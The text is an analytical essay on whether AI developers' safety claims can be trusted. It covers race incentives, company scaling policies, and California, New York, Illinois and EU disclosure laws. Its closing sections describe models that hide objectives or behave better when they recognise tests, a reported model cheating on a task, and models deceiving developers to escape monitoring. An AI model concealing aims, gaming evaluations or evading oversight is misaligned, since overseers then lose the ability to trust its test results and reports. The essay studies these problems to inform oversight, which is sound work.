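A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its win is also more likely to end in disaster. The teams keep cutting until the gain no longer outweighs the added danger. If *n* teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, each settles at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams would each choose 0.5, and five teams would each choose 0.2.

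The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weaker teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

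The race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions. This complicates the case for disclosure, because a developer that reports its models' abilities in detail also tells its rivals how far ahead it is. But the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it gives developers no general reason to keep quiet about their safeguards.

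Selling an AI system for handling benefits claims differs from this race in two ways. A developer that loses one contract can bid for the next, so it loses less by coming second than a team in the race does. But a disaster in the race wipes out everything the winner gained, whereas a wrongful refusal of benefits mainly hurts the claimant. A developer could declare its system ready too early, win the contract and still come out ahead, so it would have less to fear from cutting corners than the teams in the race do.

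### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers have said publicly that their safeguards may depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI said it would make such an adjustment only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards at a more protective level.

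A public announcement would at least alert customers. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once a rival has released something dangerous. If several companies adopted the same rule, each could stay slightly safer than the least careful competitor while all became less safe.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. Leadership also appoints the group's members, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The people who answer for the company's commercial success can therefore overrule those who assess its safety, so the problem of judging one's own cause exists inside the company too. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and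 colleagues (2025) concluded that the framework allows the chief executive to release systems with more dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic changed its policy for similar reasons. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February. The July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

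Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such promises from any developer were worthless.

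GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same, so a rival's conduct could raise its standards as well as lower them. Anthropic's explanation for the change is partly a statement against interest, since the company admitted that competition limits what it can promise. The explanation is also convenient, because the company now has fewer promises to keep. A customer could reasonably believe the admission and trust the company's longer-term promises less.

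These policies deal with catastrophes. As Coggins and colleagues note, OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy discusses AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that might one day work inside governments, but it focuses on sabotage that would make a global catastrophe more likely. A benefits model that wrongly refused 600 people a year would fall far below either threshold. If competition led the developer to spend less time testing for such errors, neither policy would oblige it to tell the agency.

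### What might keep a developer honest

A developer that misleads its customers may lose them, which gives it a reason to be careful. Suppose that overstating the benefits model's fitness would earn the developer an extra $20 million now, while exposure would cost it $50 million in later business. If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, the expected loss is $15 million, so the developer profits by exaggerating. At 50 per cent, the expected loss rises to $25 million, which is more than the developer would gain. Reputation is therefore a better check on claims about wrongful refusals than on claims about hidden aims, where exposure is less likely.

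Repeated dealings help for the same reason, but Vermeule's tennis players show how this can fail. Each player can answer a bad call with another, so both have a reason to be fair. But even players who mean to cooperate tend to see the ball in their own favour, and bad calls become more common towards the end of the match, when there is little time to retaliate.

The welfare agency relies on the model most after it dismisses its case officers, and by then it has lost much of its power to punish the developer for a false statement. Before the dismissals, it can cancel the contract and go back to deciding claims by hand. Afterwards, cancelling would stop payments to claimants, so the developer has less to fear from a dissatisfied customer, though it may still worry about what other agencies will hear.

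Large enterprise customers have more bargaining power than ordinary users. They can insist on a trial with their own records, demand access to logs or write compensation into the contract. A bank has good reason to do this because it would lose money on bad loans its model approved. But a welfare agency might save money when its model wrongly refuses claims. Pressure from customers therefore does less to protect people whose losses the customer doesn't bear.

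Some of the developer's staff may care more about safety than about the sale, and they can see evidence that the agency can't. Their objections may improve a system before anyone outside hears of it. But managers can overrule them, and outsiders may never learn that they objected. Staff can also share the company's bias without realising it, particularly if they own its shares or have spent years on the model.

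Developers' own requests for outside checks are better evidence of good faith, because such checks could expose them. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It also plans to have a disinterested outside expert review some of its risk reports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that in September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for common protocols for testing and independent assessment, mandatory monitoring for misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), and evaluations that a model must pass before release.

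Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Rules that suit a large developer may burden a smaller competitor. But a self-interested company could also want checks that work. Such checks would make its good news more believable, as in Rasmusen's argument, and if they applied to every developer, being careful would not put a company behind its rivals.

Until such rules exist, a developer can ask for them and still release its next model based on its own assessment. If Congress adopted OpenAI's proposals, the welfare agency would learn more about whether the model might have hidden aims, but it would still need someone to test how often the model wrongly refuses a valid claim.

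## What California asked developers to swear, and what became law

A legislature can't remove a developer's interest in selling its model, but it can penalize the developer for lying about the model. Supporters of such penalties expect a biased developer's statements to become more reliable when a named person has to sign them and a prosecutor can hold that person or the company accountable.

A signature may do some good even before anyone enforces it. An officer who has to vouch for the benefits model will probably want to see the test results first, and a manager may hesitate to overrule the safety staff if the record will show who signed. If something goes wrong, investigators can compare a precise statement with the developer's files. But an officer asked to vouch for something no test can establish, such as the absence of hidden aims, would have to refuse or guess.

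California came close to binding frontier developers in this way. Between March and August 2024, legislators repeatedly rewrote SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, replacing a sworn claim about the model with an unsworn account of the developer's precautions.

### A sworn claim about the model

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses the 20 March version of the bill. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or with similar abilities, which only a handful of companies could build. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

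A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These included the use of a weapon of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and equal damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. The developer had to allow a margin for safety and count abilities that outside experts could bring out by training the model further. A developer that made the determination had to certify it under penalty of perjury and send it, with reasons, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

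A developer that could certify a model escaped most of the bill's other duties. One that couldn't could still train the model, but it had to guard against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut the model down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. It could release the model with safeguards, unless an unreasonable risk remained, and then had to certify its compliance every year. The exemption gave developers a reason to certify too readily, though the threat of prosecution discouraged this.

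Under the draft, a developer that made a good-faith error still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. Thirty days was short, because a developer might not discover what its model could do until customers had used it for months.

The protection also did not cover an unreasonable determination, one that overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in the tests. A problem was foreseeable if the US AI Safety Institute, a recognised testing body or another developer of a comparable model had identified it before the release. Developers would not have to answer for dangers nobody had found, but would have to keep up with what others had learned. This gave "reasonable" a more definite meaning than it has in later state laws.

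### What perjury would have meant

Under section 118 of California's Penal Code, people commit perjury if they sign a statement under penalty of perjury and wilfully state as true something material that they know to be false. The sentence is two, three or four years. Someone who sincerely believes a false statement is not guilty. But section 125 treats signers who state without qualification something they don't know to be true as if they knew it to be false.

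An officer who certified a model after seeing a test in which it helped design a biological weapon would have committed perjury, but one who relied on thorough tests and turned out to be wrong would have committed no crime. The case is harder if the officer signed without looking at the evidence, since a prosecutor could argue that the officer had sworn to something without knowing whether it was true. The bill's wording would have given the officer some protection. "Reasonably exclude" describes the strength of the developer's evidence, so the officer would not be swearing that the model was certainly harmless.

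CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the penalties as excessively harsh, citing possible criminal liability and the deletion of models. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from a technology trade group, argued that companies would have to certify a model's safety before they began testing it, and that they could face a perjury charge if they failed to imagine every harm that any user of any app built on the model might cause. Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* noted that the Senate's Appropriations Committee had listed "increased incarceration costs" among the bill's main expenses.

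The Judiciary Committee replied that the draft did not require anyone to certify a model before training. Developers only had to determine whether they could certify it, and the committee expected that most could not. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* likewise rejected the claim that developers could go to jail for mistakes in proving a model safe. It described one critic's accusation that the Frontier Model Division had police powers to jail people for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

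Supporters argued that the bill would require little of a careful company. Wiener said that its duties followed practices that leading developers had pioneered, and the committee pointed out that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised the White House similar safeguards in 2023. An honest officer would mostly be swearing to work that the company had already agreed to do. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, wanted "legislation with real teeth". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, backed the bill but didn't think a sworn statement was enough, and asked for audits as well so that large companies would not be assessing themselves.

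California already requires applicants for food assistance, who have far less power than AI developers, to sign their forms under penalty of perjury. An applicant could be prosecuted for lying to an agency whose software supplier had sworn to nothing. But applicants mostly swear to facts they can know, such as their income and who lives with them. A developer that swore no expert could ever elicit a dangerous capability from its model would be predicting the results of experiments nobody had run.

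The opponents were therefore wrong to suggest that an honest error would lead to prison, but they had found a real weakness. If the committee was right that few developers could honestly make the determination before training, careful companies would take on the extra duties instead of certifying. The companies most likely to certify early would be those with the best evidence or the least caution, and the Frontier Model Division would have had to tell them apart.

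### From assurance to care

The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a marked-up draft from April, replaces the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption". To qualify, a developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The new name described the developer's relief from certain duties without suggesting that the state had found the model safe.

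An earlier draft had required only an annual certification of compliance from developers whose models did not qualify. The April text also required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign that certification under penalty of perjury. This requirement was more reasonable, because an officer could more easily know whether the company had followed its safety protocol than whether the model could help to build a weapon.

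The Assembly then took up the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists amendments that removed the exemption and required outside audits from 2028, a date that legislators later moved to 2026. The developer of a covered model could no longer avoid the precautions by vouching for the model, and its officers would attest to whether it had taken them.

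In August, legislators removed the penalty of perjury and replaced the certification with a "statement of compliance" to the attorney general. They also changed the developer's duty from providing reasonable assurance, which concerns the result, to taking reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct. A developer that assured the welfare agency its model would refuse no more than one valid claim in a thousand would have broken its word if the model refused five. If the developer had promised only to take reasonable care, the agency would have to show that the developer's testing was inadequate.

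Courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for centuries, and Brookings expected the change to bring more legal certainty but probably less rigour on safety. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how good its safety protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. The court could also compare the protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models, which could help a careless developer if competition had led its rivals to cut their precautions too. The bill made none of these considerations conclusive.

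The bill's opponents still objected after the concession on perjury. In a letter of 23 August, an industry coalition that included CCIA (2024), a computer and communications trade association, acknowledged that recent amendments had touched on the penalty of perjury but said they failed to address most of its main concerns. It listed the risk of liability first.

### The officer's annual statement

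The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August. Section 22603(f) required a developer to submit a statement of compliance to the attorney general every year while the model, or a version the developer controlled, remained in commercial or public use.

The chief technology officer or a more senior corporate officer had to sign, so a company could not leave the job to a junior compliance manager with no power to delay a release. The signer might still know little about the tests, but would have the authority to ask for them.

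In the statement, the officer first had to assess the nature and magnitude of the "critical harms" that the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, and give the outcome of the developer's pre-release assessment. These were disasters on the scale described in the March draft: mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from conduct by a lightly supervised model that would be a crime if a human did it. The developer could truthfully report that its model had the relevant capabilities and describe how it was controlling the danger, without having to claim that the model lacked them.

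The officer also had to assess the risk that the developer could comply with its own safety protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm. Companies seldom volunteer such information. If a developer admitted to a serious gap in its protocol, the attorney general could later use the admission against it. The officer might respond with a vague sentence about the limits of current science, but a written assessment would at least show whether the company had considered the question.

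The last required item was an account of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the tests that supported the statement, and contact details for any outsiders the company had relied on. This was probably the most useful part for an investigator, because the attorney general could call the outside testers, ask for the documents and find out whether the officer had done the checking. Outside auditors also had to examine compliance each year from 2026, which would give investigators a second account to compare with the officer's.

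Under a separate clause, the developer of a new model had to submit its first statement within 30 days after releasing the model or first using it for something other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer could therefore release the model before submitting the statement. At a million claims a year, the benefits model could decide about 82,000 cases before anyone at the developer had to sign.

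The developer also did not need to file a first statement for a derivative of a model it had already reported. Derivatives included a copy combined with other software, so a benefits system built on a covered model would usually have needed no statement of its own. A smaller firm that assembled the system without doing large-scale training would not have counted as a developer, so the people who knew most about how the model handled benefits claims might never have had to sign anything.

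### What a false statement would have cost

The bill's largest civil penalties applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could then seek up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million.

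Suppose an officer wrote that he or she had reviewed a full set of weapons tests that the company had never run. If nobody was hurt and no threat was imminent, the attorney general could still ask a court for an order to correct the statement, a declaration that the company had broken the law, and legal costs. The court could also grant other relief it thought appropriate. Damages would be hard to obtain without a victim. The bill set fines for auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its rules, even if no harm resulted, but it had no equivalent fine for the officer's false statement.

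The March draft also limited civil remedies to cases of harm or imminent risk, but a prosecutor could have charged an officer with perjury for a knowing lie even if no disaster followed. In August, legislators removed perjury without adding a fine for false statements, which took away the main punishment for lying itself. The signature still identified someone who could be questioned, but signing a false statement carried much less legal risk than it would have under the March draft.

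### Why the governor refused to sign

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He accepted that California might have to act before Congress, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He did not object to the officer's statement or mention perjury in the message.

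He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It could impose strict standards on a large model that performed a trivial task and ignore a small one that decided who received welfare payments. His complaint is very close to the distinction between catastrophic risk and fitness for authority, because a developer could have complied with every clause of SB 1047 without considering whether an agency should let the developer's model refuse a claim.

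The working group that Newsom appointed after the veto reported in June 2025, and legislators drew on its recommendations for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law still selects models by computing power and concentrates on catastrophes, so it does little to address Newsom's complaint about critical decisions.

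### SB 53: a fine for the falsehood itself

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, does not require any officer to sign anything. Frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them.

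The law then prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they are following their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and does not have to show that the statement hurt anyone. A lie about weapons tests in a system card could therefore lead to a fine under SB 53 even if nothing went wrong, whereas a similar lie to the attorney general under the final SB 1047 would not have triggered that bill's main penalties.

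The ban does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer wrongly states in a publication that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. If the staff tested the model thoroughly and believed the results, the exception should protect the company. If they believed the claim but had skipped an obvious test, a court could still find the statement unreasonable. The exception would not protect a developer whose staff had seen the model fail and left that out.

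SB 53 can therefore penalize carelessness that often would not amount to perjury, though the penalty is much milder because the company pays a fine and nobody risks prison. The March draft of SB 1047 defined "reasonable" by reference to problems that other developers or testing bodies had already found. SB 53 does not, so courts will have to decide how much checking a company must do before it publishes a claim.

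Late in the process, legislators responded to opponents by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. A $1 million penalty seems unlikely to deter companies of this size, and without audits the attorney general has fewer ways to discover a false statement.

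SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalties apply only to large ones. A frontier developer with revenues of $400 million would break the law by lying about its tests for weapons risks, but would face no fine under SB 53.

A ban on false statements may also encourage silence. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post explaining the law, one participant said that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, and another replied that they could always have more. A separate comment judged the penalty for false statements made in bad faith worthwhile overall, provided developers had to say enough about the risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish something but lets them choose most of the detail. A company worried about liability could meet the requirement with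 short, cautious summaries that would be hard to prove false.

The law holds developers to their promises as well as their descriptions, so a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face the same $1 million penalty. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Some of the law's other provisions could expose false statements. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. They must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days. These include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 never requires developers to state that their models have no hidden aims. The closest it comes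 is this requirement to report some of the evidence of such aims.

None of this would help the welfare agency much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. If the developer told the agency that its model wrongly refused one valid claim in a thousand, knowing the true figure was one in fifty, the ban would not cover the statement. The agency would have to rely on its contract or on general fraud laws. The developer's published report must list the model's intended uses, which might well include benefits decisions, but the developer does not have to show that the model is fit to make them.

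### New York and Illinois follow

New York's law began with higher penalties and then moved closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

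The ban on false statements in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's almost word for word, including the good-faith exception. Both laws also leave a gap for smaller developers, because their civil penalties apply only to large ones. The disclosure rules differ more, since New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each part. The added detail gives an investigator more to check.

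Large developers operating in New York will also have to file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator every two years. The statement gives the company's legal names, addresses, main owners and contacts, which will help officials find someone to question but not assess whether a model is safe.

Illinois has added an outside check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's law on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties begin a year later. The false-statement rule and its good-faith exception match California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the penalties match New York's.

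Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the company has substantially complied, and examines its internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results, but nobody at the developer has to sign a matching statement. This in effect moves the signature from the developer, who knows the system best, to an auditor with less at stake in the result.

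The audit covers the developer's legal duties on transparency and catastrophic risk, so an auditor could find a company fully compliant without examining any decisions about benefits claims.

### Europe's signed declaration

The EU's AI Act addresses the welfare agency's problem more directly because it regulates systems partly by their use. The provider of a benefits system assesses its own compliance, then signs a declaration containing the information listed in Annex V. The declaration must identify the system and the provider, and state that the system conforms with the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. It must also give the name and function of the person who signs.

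This declaration concerns a particular system, and the requirements behind it bear on fitness. The provider must design the system to be appropriately accurate and so that people can oversee it, override its decisions and stop it. If a benefits model issued refusals too quickly for any officer to realistically intervene, its provider would have trouble justifying the declaration. But the Act does not set an acceptable rate of wrongful refusals, and a provider could honestly judge 0.1 per cent appropriate when claimants would not.

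Under Article 99, a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that signs a declaration for a system that does not meet the requirements has broken its duties, and the maximum rises to €15 million or 3 per cent. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximums are €200 million and €600 million. Small and medium-sized companies face whichever limit is lower, so such a benefits supplier with a turnover of €40 million could pay at most €400,000 for incorrect information and €1.2 million for the faulty system.

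The Act has no general good-faith exception like California's. Authorities consider whether a company acted intentionally or negligently when setting a fine, so an honest mistake may reduce the fine without removing liability. The rules on fines have applied since August 2025, but the duty to sign a declaration for a benefits system does not start until 2 December 2027.

The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has separate duties and does not sign a declaration of conformity for it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, if they intentionally or negligently supply incorrect information. A small supplier could therefore be the only company that vouches for the benefits system, even though a much larger company trained the model.

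### The laws compared

The table includes both ends of SB 1047's development, although neither version became law. The dates are those on which the main duties begin.

| Law or bill | Who signs | What the developer claims | Standard of fault | Maximum penalty | Does it address authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 draft | The developer certifies under penalty of perjury | It can reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Knowing falsehood for perjury; protection for good-faith errors that are reasonable and promptly reported | Four years in prison for perjury; civil penalties of 10 per cent of development costs, then 30 per cent, after harm or imminent risk | No |
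| SB 1047, final text (vetoed September 2024) | Chief technology officer or a more senior officer | It has complied, with an assessment of possible harms and of the limits of its precautions | Reasonable care for the main safety duties; none specified for the statement | 10 per cent of computing costs, then 30 per cent, after harm or imminent risk | Only where a lightly supervised model could cause a disaster |
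| California, SB 53 (January 2026) | Nobody | What it publishes about catastrophic risk and its own framework | Materially false or misleading, unless made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Only where an unsupervised model could cause a disaster |
| New York, RAISE Act (January 2027) | Nobody signs a safety statement | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only | As in California |
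| Illinois (January 2027; audits from 2028) | The lead auditor signs the audit report | As in California, with an outside report on compliance | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million | As in California |
| EU AI Act, benefits systems (December 2027) | A named person on the provider's behalf | The system meets the Act's requirements | None specified; intent and negligence affect the fine | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breach of duties; €7.5 million or 1 per cent for incorrect information | Partly, through accuracy and human oversight |

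## The case that no developer can yet make the claim truthfully

Suppose the company selling the benefits model is honest, and its chief technology officer is willing to sign a statement about the model under penalty of perjury. People who hold the fourth view would still advise the officer not to swear that the model has no hidden aims, or that it is fit to decide every claim alone. Both statements might be true, and the officer might believe them, but the company lacks the evidence to know.

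A neutral auditor would face the same difficulty, so replacing the developer with someone more trustworthy would not help. The objection applies only to the strongest claims. Those who raise it mostly accept that a developer can truthfully report test results or measure an error rate.

### Two models with the same record

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model that hides a trait during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had it. For example, one version of the benefits model might decide each claim on its merits. Another might refuse doubtful claims to keep total payments low, but behave like the first whenever it seems to be under test. Both would score perfectly on any number of such tests.

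Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is of the second kind. If both kinds would certainly pass, a perfect score leaves the chance at 5 per cent. If the second kind would fail half the time, a perfect score lowers the chance to about 2.6 per cent. The value of a perfect score therefore depends on how often a concealing model would fail, which nobody knows.

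Bad results are more informative, because a single break-in proves an ability that a thousand failed attempts can't rule out. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for some kinds of claim and reject it for others, and their distinction would apply to the benefits model like this:

| Claim | Is behavioural evidence enough? |
|---|---|
| It refuses valid claims from men and women at similar rates | Yes |
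| It stays accurate when applicants misspell names or leave fields blank | Yes |
| It can break into the payment database | Yes, if it does so in a test |
| It has no hidden objective | No |
| It does not deceive anyone | No |

A model that recognised tests could also cheat on the first two, but the agency can recheck those later by comparing refusals and appeals across groups of real claimants.

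Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the argument and points out that a model may behave differently under test without scheming, either because it learned some quirk of the test material or because it pursues different goals in different settings. Behaviour under test can't show which explanation is right, and the developer would need to know that to fix the problem.

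### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu also compare what laws require with what outsiders can check. They rank access on a scale from seeing only a model's outputs, through seeing documents, to partial and then full access to the model's internals. For each law, they estimate how much access the accepted evidence presupposes and how much independent verifiers can routinely get. The difference is the audit gap.

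They looked at 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. Singapore's AI Verify, which turns general principles into specific tests, came closest to matching what verifiers can do. They judged that special access arrangements could close the gap for the EU's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, but that verifiers don't yet have the access they need to check catastrophic-risk claims under California's SB 53.

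These ratings depend partly on judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the official text. They also write as if laws commonly required evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but SB 53, for example, does not. Their estimate of outsiders' access reflects voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI agreed to let assessors work inside the company.

The audit gap is a problem for outsiders, but the developer has full access to the model. It can truthfully vouch for the model's aims only if someone with that access knows how to identify them.

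### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Even if a model hides nothing, its developer can have less certainty than a perfect test score suggests. If the model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent (three divided by the number of tests, known as the rule of three). If agencies and banks around the world used the model for 100 million decisions, it could still fail in up to about 30,000 of them.

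To bring the figure down to 100, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. The tests would also have to be independent. If the developer took 100 past claims and reworded each one 100 times, it would have closer to 100 tests than 10,000, and the failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

The calculation fails if the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Suppose the model makes mistakes only when it doesn't recognise a test. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise provide information about real use. In every row below, the developer has seen 10,000 perfect results.

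| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that carry information | Highest failure rate the results allow | Failures possible in 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| All | 0 | No limit | Any number |

A developer that doesn't know which row it is in can truthfully report the 10,000 results, but it can't turn them into a promise about real decisions.

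### How often models recognise a test

Some current models seem to behave better when they know what a test is for. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

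If real work resembles the version without the extra line, a tester whose materials revealed their purpose would have seen only about a fifth of the cheating. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one very obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Anthropic has also looked in its models' internal activity for signs that they recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test, and to let that shape a substantive choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32 per cent for Opus 5. The company said little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader can't tell how much to adjust the audit's findings.

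It isn't obvious whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and a false description moved them in the opposite direction from a true one. This may help explain what peralice saw, because the added line revealed both that there was a benchmark and what it measured.

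Tests may therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. That error is safer for the public than the opposite one, but a developer still can't vouch for a model without knowing the size and direction of the error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on the testing so often that the results were unreliable.

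Testers can respond by making their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four frontier models in the role of coding assistant inside an AI company. The models could not reliably tell these scenarios from real deployment, and the researchers found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. This result is much stronger evidence than a clean record on tests that a model recognizes as tests, though it covers only one kind of misconduct in one job.

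A welfare agency could go further by running the benefits model on live claims for several months while officers still made the decisions. Because the claims would be real, the model couldn't tell from them that it was being tested. But it might still behave differently once the officers were gone, if it could tell that nobody was checking.

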